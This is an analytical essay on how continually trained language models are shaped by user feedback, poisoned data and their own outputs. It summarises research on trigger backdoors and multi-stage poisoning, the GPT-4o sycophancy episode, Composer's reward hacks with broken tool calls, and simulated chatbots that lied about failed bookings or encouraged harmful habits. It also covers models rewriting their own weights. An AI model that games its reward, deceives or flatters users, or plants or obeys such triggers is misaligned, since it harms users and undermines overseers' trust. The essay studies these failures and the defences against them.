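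Churina and colleagues also found that a model would give the right answer at one checkpoint after another and then switch suddenly, within a short stretch of training. A developer who expected the model to change smoothly, as a running average does, might watch for gradual drift and see nothing until the answer had flipped.

The figure of 250 documents applies only to one narrow behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complicated behaviours need more poison. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the model from English to German, so an attacker may have to keep contributing poisoned text to maintain the effect in a system that is always learning.

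### Poison in more than one stage

A developer usually trains a chatbot in several stages, each with different data. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers, and a later stage trains it on people's preferences between responses. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data in both stages to plant a phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

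Changing just 90 of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples that taught the model to refuse (2%) was enough to make the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then brought the success rate close to zero, so a developer who tested the model at that point would have concluded that the problem was gone.

Sanderson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reward model, as in Rando and Tramèr's attack, and compared poisoning one stage with poisoning both. The attack failed when they poisoned only the fine-tuning data or only 5% of the preference data, but doing both succeeded in the larger models. The two contributions multiply, much like the attacker's and the developer's in the running average, so a security team that examined each dataset separately could approve both.

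With DPO, the contributions were closer to a sum. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone worked 92.8% of the time, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference data together worked every time. Sanderson and colleagues treat these as equal budgets, but the percentages are of different datasets, and 0.5% of the 4,500 refusal examples is only about 23. Placement also mattered, since poisoning 2% early on and 0.5% later succeeded just 60.8% of the time.

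These combinations require both stages to use the same trigger. Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two attackers who didn't know about each other and chose different trigger phrases. Neither attack strengthened the other to a comparable degree, and when a prompt contained both phrases, the later stage's poison largely determined the result.

One ordinary user might be able to influence both preference training and fine-tuning, because a rated conversation can supply a rating for the first and text for the second. Whether the same conversation is used in both depends on how the developer sorts its data.

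Poisoned data can also have a lasting effect without changing a model's weights. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) attacked an AI agent that keeps a file of written advice for itself and revises it by comparing its answers with reference answers. The attackers could contribute questions and reference answers, but couldn't edit the model or the file directly. They poisoned 30% of 400 quiz questions, and in all three runs the agent wrote their rule into its file. It then gave the planted answer to all 200 test questions that contained the trigger and to none of the 200 that didn't. Deleting the rule stopped the behaviour in the one run where Koh and colleagues tried it, which is far simpler than removing one person's influence from a set of weights.

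The same attack failed on spreadsheet tasks. The part of the system that turns mistakes into advice received the poisoned examples, but it wrote general lessons and dropped the exact details that the attack needed. When Koh and colleagues told it to keep such details, a later step that limits the number of edits still sometimes removed them. Outsiders supplied the same kind of poison in both cases, and whether it lasted depended on the developer's design and the model's summaries.

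### Attacks, campaigns and ordinary preferences

All these experiments concern a *deliberate attack*, in which someone picks a target and supplies data to reach it. Outsiders can also influence a model through a *coordinated campaign*, in which many people or accounts push in the same direction, or through the *unplanned combined effect* of ordinary users' preferences. All three can change the same weights by the same route, but they differ in who intended the result and how easily a developer can notice it.

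The 4chan users who shared instructions for baiting Tay were running a loosely organised campaign. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates what a more disciplined campaign could do by posting comments on public web pages, which developers collect as training text. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section. Software that extracts the text kept 71.9% of the comments, and the filters of one openly documented pipeline then passed 5.5% of those pages. Multiplying these three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page will get into the training data.

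At that rate, a campaign would have to try about 190,000 pages to place the 250 documents that sufficed for Souly and colleagues, which is a lot for volunteers but feasible for automated accounts. Graf and colleagues tested saved copies of pages instead of posting propaganda on real ones, so their estimate doesn't account for the spam protection that some sites have. The campaigners control only the number and content of their comments. Website owners determine the first factor in the chain, and developers and their data suppliers determine the other two.

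Graf and colleagues then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the gap fell to less than three percentage points, so the developer's later training removed most of the effect without anyone needing to know about the poisoning.

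Citroën owners who sincerely praise their cars in comment sections would produce much the same text as a poisoning campaign. If they are only trying to persuade other drivers, they are not poisoning the model by the definition used here, although the effect on it could be identical. Some groups do try to influence the algorithm, for reasons they would openly defend. Sanderson and colleagues describe a field called algorithmic collective action, which studies people who jointly change their data to steer a learning system towards their own goals, and note that it is mathematically related to poisoning. An investigator who has only the training data may be unable to tell a coordinated campaign from sincere praise, or one person with a thousand accounts from a thousand people.

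Users' combined feedback can change a model in ways nobody intended. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly improving chatbots in production, describes this happening when the developers trained models to predict users' thumbs-ups. People tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, where thanks, good wishes and flattery are common, so the prediction models learned to score flattery highly. People also tended to skip the button after a useful clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the models learned to favour long answers over questions. A similar process contributed to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for being too agreeable.

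This may be the hardest of the three for a developer to stop. In the running-average example, suppose there is no attacker, the developer wants the system to stay at 0, and ordinary users all send values close to 0.5. After 100 inputs the average has moved by about 0.32, as far as the attacker moved it by sending 10s. The cap of 2, which removed four-fifths of the attacker's effect, now does nothing because no single input is unusual. Discarding suspicious accounts wouldn't help either. The developers in *CharacterFlywheel* changed how they used the ratings. After a failed experiment, they stopped training their chatbots directly on predicted thumbs-ups and kept the prediction only as one extra score for ranking candidate responses.

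## Identifying what the developer decides

In *CharacterFlywheel*, developers at Meta changed what ratings did, without anyone having to rate chatbots differently. Developers keep this kind of power even when users supply every training example. It is easiest to see in Tab, the Cursor feature that suggests a programmer's next edit.

### One set of programmers, three models

Cursor's actual rewards for Tab are complicated, but the simplified ones that Jackson and colleagues use as an illustration are enough to show the developer's part. With rewards of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, making a suggestion raises the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

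The same reasoning gives the threshold for any other rewards. Let *a* be the reward for an accepted suggestion, *b* the penalty for a rejected one and *s* the score for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion pays when

*ap* − *b*(1 − *p*) > *s*, which means *p* > (*b* + *s*) / (*a* + *b*).

Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 raise the threshold to 40%, and rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 lower it to 10%. Scoring silence at −0.1 would also lower the threshold, to 15% with rewards of 0.75 and −0.25, because the model would receive a small penalty for showing nothing.

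Suppose Tab runs in 3,000 situations. Programmers would accept its best suggestion 15% of the time in 1,000 of them, 30% of the time in another 1,000, and 60% of the time in the last 1,000. A model that has learned each reward perfectly would behave as follows.

| Rewards (accepted, rejected) | Threshold | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, −0.1 | 10% | 3,000 | 1,050 | 1,950 |
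| 0.75, −0.25 | 25% | 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 0.6, −0.4 | 40% | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

The programmers have the same tastes in every row, but the first model interrupts them three times as often as the last. Their tastes still matter because *p* depends on them. If the programmers became fussier and the 30% fell to 20%, a model trained with 0.75 and −0.25 would learn to drop those suggestions, even though the developer had changed nothing.

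The Tab model that Cursor trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions is almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The net effect was to remove suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

Cursor also decided to let programmers' reactions change Tab's weights. GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, instead used a small separate program to filter suggestions in 2022, according to an outside analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite. The program scored each suggestion using 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid any that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. They thought a similar filter would work for Tab, but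 preferred a model that didn't produce bad suggestions. The same reactions could therefore have trained a filter and left the main model unchanged, which matters when deciding whether users modified that model.

Han and colleagues ran an experiment on real people that is comparable to the table's arithmetic. They trained three versions of a Meta chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). They then randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose from about 100 per 100,000 messages with a weight of 0 to 110 with a weight of 0.1 (9.7% more) and 128 with a weight of 0.3 (28% more).

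The chatbot got more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. Both versions trained on hearts sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions, probably because people tend to give hearts to messages that close a conversation. The developers had the same million examples of user behaviour in all three cases, but with the weight at zero, those examples had no effect on the chatbot.

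### A new Composer every five hours

Each five-hour training cycle of Composer, Cursor's model for larger tasks, uses billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from programmers' sessions with the current version. Before releasing the next version, Jackson and colleagues run it through Cursor's own tests, including one called CursorBench, to check that it isn't significantly worse.

Live A/B tests of Composer 1.5 suggest that the process works. The model's edits stayed in programmers' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. But Cursor chose what to measure, and an insecure edit counts as a success if the programmer keeps it without noticing the flaw.

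Cursor has also had to rewrite parts of Composer's reward when the model found ways to avoid bad scores. When training Composer 2.5, a later version, Cursor also gave written hints to a "teacher" model, which changed the teacher's probabilities for the next piece of text. Training then adjusted Composer's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at that point in the conversation. Cursor used this method to adjust Composer's coding style and the way it communicates, so some of the model's habits come from the company rather than its customers.

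### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Although nobody had attacked the system, the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please is called *sycophancy*.

OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

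A small example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer leads by

0.2(1 − *w*) − 0.4*w* = 0.2 − 0.6*w*.

The candid answer scores higher when *w* is below one third. It leads by 0.08 when *w* is 0.2, but the flattering answer leads by 0.04 when *w* is 0.4, so raising *w* from 0.2 to 0.4 would make training favour flattery even if no user changed a rating. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the company's teams reached the same diagnosis, that they had given too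 much weight to exchanges users liked.

OpenAI had tested the update before release, and the results looked good both in its standard tests and in an A/B test with a small share of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that engineers had made many candidates and that the winner, called HH internally, stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, although its own guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

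OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts might be true if the channel was not part of the formal testing. Either way, OpenAI's decision-makers had a favourable A/B test and an unfavourable human judgement, and they went with the test.

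The users had done nothing unusual. They pressed thumbs-up on answers they liked, and a small group preferred HH when they tried it. Their ratings must have existed before the April update, since OpenAI trained on them, so the change was in how the company used them. The users' taste for agreeable answers set the direction of the change, and with different tastes the same reward might have produced a blunter chatbot. But OpenAI turned the ratings into a reward, chose their weight, combined this with other changes and released the result despite its testers' doubts.

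Users complained almost immediately. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the worst of the behaviour, and the next day it began restoring an older version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, described that version as more balanced and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight than short-term feedback. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, a March update called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. The company did not go back further than GG because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

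### How well the defences work

A developer that trains on users' input can protect itself in several ways, the oldest of which is to remove bad data. Meta studied this in 2022 while running BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot intended to learn from conversations. Paid reviewers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those (about 13% of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate.

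In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested several filters on a simpler task. They trained a small program to recognise unsafe messages from 200 examples that simulated users had marked as safe or unsafe. The program's error rate was 4% when every user was honest and 31% when half the users were trolls who gave the wrong answer 80% of the time.

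Their basic filter trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the users' answers in the rest, and removed examples where the two disagreed. This cut errors to 19%, and to 12% when they also removed every user who disagreed with the model too often. Knowing exactly which answers were false would have cut errors to 8%, so judging users by their whole record achieved most of the possible improvement. When there were no trolls, the filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5% because it threw away some honest answers.

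The filters failed against what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who submit only subtly worded unsafe messages and mark all of them as safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter and 28% with the filter that had worked best on ordinary trolls. This is probably because nobody in the data had marked such messages correctly, so the filter had no honest answers to compare them with. Similarly, a filter that flags users who disagree with everyone else won't detect flattery that nearly everyone likes.

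Meta's later work relies less on identifying trolls. Han and colleagues kept nearly all their data and used a separate safety score. *CharacterFlywheel* describes removing private and unsafe material, thinning out near-duplicates and capping conversations with any one chatbot character at 3% of the sample. The thinning should also hinder an attacker who submits the same prompt hundreds of times, although that isn't its stated purpose. More importantly, the main reward came from trained annotators, so a troll who got past the filters could affect only a minor part of the score.

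Using another AI model as the filter has had mixed results. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-ups from simulated users and had a second model veto harmful conversations before the chatbots were trained on them. In one task, the booking system failed when a chatbot tried to book travel for a user. Without the veto, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the veto, it stopped lying but learned to talk the user out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

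A developer can limit each user's influence without knowing who is lying. Google's Gboard, a phone keyboard that learns from typing, uses a mathematical limit called *differential privacy*. Training must produce statistically almost the same model whether or not any one person's data is included. Google achieves this by restricting how often each device takes part and adding random noise. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that Google first used differential privacy in a released Gboard model in February 2022 and that all new Gboard language models must now use it. The purpose is privacy, but the limit also means that one person can't do much to poison the model.

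This protection reduces accuracy somewhat, especially when few people contribute data. The loss can be acceptable, since *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports improvements over earlier models in live A/B tests. Multiple accounts are a bigger weakness, because the guarantee loosens as more accounts act together. In the measure Google uses, it loosens with the square of their number, so it is 10,000 times looser for 100 accounts.

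A simple quota has the same weakness, but it makes an attack harder. Hillel and colleagues found that the success of feedback poisoning depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, so a large user base is a poor defence by itself. If a developer used at most five ratings from each account, the 200 poisoned records in their experiment would require 40 accounts instead of one.

Other defences apply after training. For *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta gave each candidate version to about 10% of users for a week and compared them with another 10% who kept the current version. Seven of the eight versions it tested after the public launch increased use of the product. The exception, version 12, reduced the amount of use among active users by 2.9%.

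Data that the developer had kept out of training also pointed to the problem. Meta's reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. The developers concluded that they had optimized the chatbot too heavily for one imperfect score. They set a limit of 65% on such win rates, and the next three versions stayed within it and increased use again. One failure and three recoveries are weak evidence for that exact limit, but the comparison was still useful because the two win rates could differ.

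OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was not independent of the training. It measured whether people liked the new version, and the training had just made the model better at being liked. A longer test would not necessarily have helped, because people might have kept enjoying the flattery for weeks.

Delay is also hard to combine with online updates. A week-long test would last longer than 33 of Composer's cycles. If Cursor held each version back for a week, it would be training on reactions to a model many versions older, which the short cycle is meant to avoid. Faults also become harder to reverse, since undoing one that entered a week ago could mean discarding more than 30 later updates.

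### Control without foresight

Someone at Cursor or OpenAI might object that the developer's control is only formal. No staff could read 400 million requests a day, and nobody chooses the individual weights. Han and colleagues concede that a reward defined by users is harder to interpret than one defined by researchers. If a developer can't foresee what millions of people will teach its model, then perhaps the users control it, even though the developer owns the servers.

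Williams and colleagues' experiments lend this some support. In one, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while still treating nearly everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no worse than before. Because the users were simulated and their descriptions included their vulnerability, the 2% figure may not apply to real people. But a developer who looked only at averages could easily miss such a change.

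The objection is weaker for GPT-4o, because people had foreseen that kind of failure. Williams and colleagues published their warning about training on thumbs-ups in November 2024, five months before the update. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Nobody could have predicted which bad business idea ChatGPT would praise, but OpenAI didn't need to know that to test for flattery or give thumbs-ups less weight.

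A developer can also control how much users change a model, even if it doesn't know what they will teach it. Cursor doesn't know which suggestions programmers will reject tomorrow, but it can choose the acceptance rate that its rewards push the model towards. Han and colleagues could remove the influence of a million people's heart reactions by changing one number. Commercial pressure may make a company reluctant to limit its users' influence. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI was aiming to raise its number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. But the developer still makes the decision even when it costs money, as OpenAI did when it kept GG.

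The objection does hold for harm that nobody is looking for, since a developer can't reverse a change it hasn't noticed. The developer partly controls how much it notices. In spring 2025, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. After releasing GPT-5 that August, it analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

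## Identifying what the model contributes to its own training

A developer can choose a reward without choosing how the model will earn it. The model can affect its own updates in four ways, from weakest to strongest: by producing the outputs that users react to, by exploiting the scoring, by influencing the people who rate it, and by writing or choosing the update itself. Every model that learns from its users does the first, but models that write their own updates have appeared mainly in research.

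### Outputs that shape the next batch of data

Users can rate only what a model shows them. If Cursor's Tab model never suggests an edit, no programmer can accept it, and Cursor's records won't show whether anyone would have. A model therefore influences its training data even if it has no aims.

*CharacterFlywheel* compared two chatbots trained from the same starting point, one on recent conversations with the latest version of a real product and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, active users used the first chatbot 10.6% more. The training conversations include the chatbot's own messages, so its habits can return as training material. The chatbots overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", and tended to copy such patterns when they appeared earlier in a conversation. The developers wrote a program to remove this repetition from the training data, which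 reduced repetition in live use by 60%.

A model's outputs can also change its users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score better by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. People with unusual tastes might leave, or those who stay might come to like what it shows them. Krueger et al. call any change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour "auto-induced distributional shift". *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) concerns a political version, in which people with different politics choose different models and their feedback pushes the models further apart.

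Krueger and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would improve its score, and that the incentive is "hidden" if training would not lead the system to that behaviour. Training a recommender only on today's clicks does not reward it for changing tomorrow's users, so its incentive to change them should stay hidden. They tested whether a different training method could expose such an incentive, even with the same reward.

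One test is a game in which a program cooperates or defects in each round. Its reward depends on that move and its previous one.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A program trained only on the current reward should learn to defect, although always defecting earns −0.5 a round and always cooperating earns 0. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now and improving its future situation.

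With ordinary training, the programs hardly ever cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%. The programs then often cooperated, especially in large populations. They didn't need to plan ahead, because a program that happened to cooperate had improved its own conditions by the next comparison, so it scored well and the procedure copied it. Programs trained with one standard method kept cooperating in three of five runs even without this selection.

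In a simulated news service, the same selection procedure made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed its audience and their interests faster. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations change people, so the result doesn't show whether real ones do, but it does suggest that a training method can amplify such changes. They also tried moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier moves. This largely solved the problem in the game but not in the news service.

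Companies that test several versions of a chatbot and keep the most popular one select in a similar way. If a version makes people want more of what it offers during a week-long test, that change will appear in the results as an improvement. A simple game is weak evidence about commercial chatbots, but the mechanism requires only selection, which these companies already use.

### Composer's reward hacks

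A model affects its own training more directly through *reward hacking*, which means learning to score well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward itself from gaps in the surrounding system, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Cursor's Composer exploited two weaknesses, roughly one of each kind.

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. The gap arose because Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, an invalid call therefore prevented a negative reward. Composer began to make invalid calls on such tasks, and Cursor responded by counting them as negative examples.

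Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and a flaw let it avoid penalties by not writing code. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward pushed Composer back toward editing, so its rate of editing would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

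Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes reward hacking both more likely and easier to catch. A model can exploit any part of the update pipeline, but real users are trying to get something done and react badly when they can't. This argument is reasonable for broken tool calls but weaker for flattery, which users often like.

In their account, Composer "figured out" that it could avoid a negative reward by "deliberately" producing a broken call. These words suggest that Composer understood the scoring and acted on it. But training could have produced the same behaviour in a model without that understanding, as a simplified example shows.

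Suppose that, on a certain kind of task, the model produces a broken call with probability *q* and otherwise makes a genuine attempt. A successful attempt scores 1, a failed one scores −1, and a broken call counts as 0 because the pipeline discards it. If attempts succeed with probability *p*, their average score is 2*p* − 1. The policy gradient method then changes the log-odds of a broken call (the logarithm of *q*/(1 − *q*)) by an expected amount proportional to

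*q*(1 − *q*) · (0 − (2*p* − 1)) = *q*(1 − *q*)(1 − 2*p*).

This is positive when *p* is below one half, so training makes broken calls more common on tasks that the model usually fails and less common on tasks that it usually completes. The first few broken calls can be accidents. Each failure makes another attempt less likely, which makes broken calls more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. The model only has to respond differently to hard and easy tasks to produce this pattern, even though it looks like a decision to avoid bad scores.

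### Telling an aim from a habit

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can reliably earn high rewards without any internal concept of reward. They call a model "reward-seeking" only to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward.

A model's written reasoning is the most obvious place to look for such beliefs. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models that acknowledged a game's rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and that almost always cheated again after cheating once. It treats both as signs of intent. The repetition rules out luck, but a trained habit would also lead a model to cheat repeatedly.

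Written reasoning can also be misleading. When Williams and colleagues asked their trained chatbots to reason before replying, the chatbots nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Training had rewarded the advice but never involved written reasoning, so the justifications may have been rationalisations rather than causes of the advice.

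In the coding experiments of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only once a model could measurably predict what the automatic evaluator would accept. This timing is consistent with the prediction driving the hacking, but both might simply develop at around the same time as a model becomes more capable.

The best test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did this with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's these preferences are swapped. They then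 gave both copies a programming task that the copies could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

A version from earlier in training broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they said that it rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would not depend so heavily on invented documents about the grader.

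Both sets of documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since both reduced promise-breaking in the earlier version. But this would affect both copies, so the difference between their rates is more informative than either rate alone. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

The method was also applied to gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. The grader's supposed preferences shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, and that of a version trained to reward-hack by 86. Reward hacking might therefore begin as a habit that training happens to reinforce, and later make the model more responsive to its grader's supposed preferences.

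Cursor could run a similar test on the version of Composer that produced broken calls. It would train one copy on documents saying that the pipeline discards such calls, and another on documents saying that it counts them as failures. If the second copy produced far fewer broken calls, Composer would be acting on beliefs about its scoring. If the documents changed both copies' beliefs but the copies still behaved the same, a habit would be more likely. (Formal tests of agency also check whether a system would act differently if its actions had different consequences.) The success of Cursor's fix can't distinguish between these explanations, because a penalty would teach the model to stop in either case.

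If Composer only had a habit of making broken calls, penalising them should end the habit. But if it was tracking what its grader rewarded, the same tendency could reappear wherever the scoring has another gap.

### Influencing the people who give ratings

Composer's hacks exploited the way Cursor turned programmers' reactions into scores. A model can also earn better ratings by changing what the raters know, believe or do. Williams and colleagues studied this by training chatbots on ratings from simulated users.

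The experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. In each round, the users rated the latest version's replies, and KTO, the method also used in the feedback-poisoning experiment, updated the weights. The experiments used about 128,000 different opening situations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the chatbot had behaved well in nearly all of these situations before the first round.

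In two of the settings, the chatbots learned preferences that their users already had. Some users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Others rewarded agreement with their political opinions. These preferences were fixed, so the chatbots didn't really influence the users. The travel chatbot, however, did affect what its raters knew when it lied about failed bookings, because they couldn't see the failures for themselves.

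The clearest case of influence involved users who were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot's advice affected whether they did it, and how they felt afterwards affected their rating. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, because users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience.

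If the chatbot can tell the 2% of therapy users who rewarded harmful advice from the others, its targeting of them is less surprising, because each group's ratings then mostly affect how it treats that group. Ratings from the other 98% don't correct its behaviour towards the 2%, just as ratings of recipes don't correct a falsehood about an imaginary animal. The chatbot still targeted these users when their descriptions no longer called them gullible. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, which improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but reduced the harm only slightly. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same kind of training.

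Later work has made the simulated ratings more believable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that real people gave to conversations with Claude. It found that users tended to rate conversations favourably even when these could disempower them, for example by weakening their judgement. The paper warns that training on such ratings could encourage more conversations of this kind. However, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a better reply. The study also didn't train a model on the ratings, so it doesn't show that training would have this effect.

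*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports misalignment in models trained to win over simulated audiences. It also gives a reason to expect less misalignment with real people, who can check claims against other sources and penalise fabrications, but does not test this. The GPT-4o update suggests that people are less likely to penalise flattery than fabrication.

### Models that write their own updates

A model's contribution is greatest when it produces the update itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system at MIT called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material. The weights change by the step

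θ′ = SFT(θ, SE),

where θ stands for the current weights, SE for a "self-edit" that the model has written, SFT for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and θ′ for the new weights.

In the main experiment, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, read a passage and wrote a list of its implications. A program fine-tuned the model on the passage and the list, then tested it with questions without showing it the passage. An outer loop used the results to reinforce the kind of list that had helped most. The experiment used two rounds of 50 passages.

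| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| Passage and notes written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Passage and the model's notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, wrote notes that worked almost as well as SEAL's. In this test, the quality of the notes mattered more than whether the model had written them itself. SEAL had a clearer advantage when the model learned 200 passages at once, answering 43.8% of questions correctly with SEAL's notes and 39.4% with GPT-4.1's.

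In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, including the size of the training step and how to vary the examples, for instance by rotating them. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before the outer loop, but a configuration designed by people reached 100%. The test had only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because the model could solve them with suitable training.

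People still set up most of the process. They chose the passages, told the model to list implications, provided the questions and correct answers, wrote the fine-tuning program and decided which settings the model could choose from. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could be any program that changes the system, but SEAL's model chooses only data and settings for a fixed update procedure. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a future model could write its own test questions, which would give it some control over the reward as well as the training material. They also found that SEAL gradually forgot earlier passages as it made more edits, so continual self-editing would need a way to protect old knowledge.

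Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed the training program. They gave the language model Qwen3.5-27B access to a copy of its own weights and asked it to become better at competition mathematics. The model wrote short programs that changed the weights directly, without gradients. It could compare the edited copy with the original on practice problems, then submit or withdraw the edit.

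The original model often ran out of space before finishing an answer. In one session, it compared its internal calculations on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction, *u*, in which they differed. It then changed two matrices (tables of weights) in an early layer by the rule

*W* ← *W* − 0.05*uu*ᵀ*W*,

which removes 5% of what the matrix *W* contributes in that direction. On new problems, its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

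Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra check. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, their program tested the edit once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. The best edit added 0.5 to one set of weights in every layer of a particular type and raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. Fewer answers ran out of space, so the edit probably helped the model finish its work rather than teach it new mathematics.

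The accuracy of the version in use rose over the eight sessions, but each session started from the original weights, and any submitted edit replaced the previous one rather than adding to it. Fan and colleagues propose letting an edited model work on itself again, which would be closer to the runaway self-improvement that some bans are meant to prevent.

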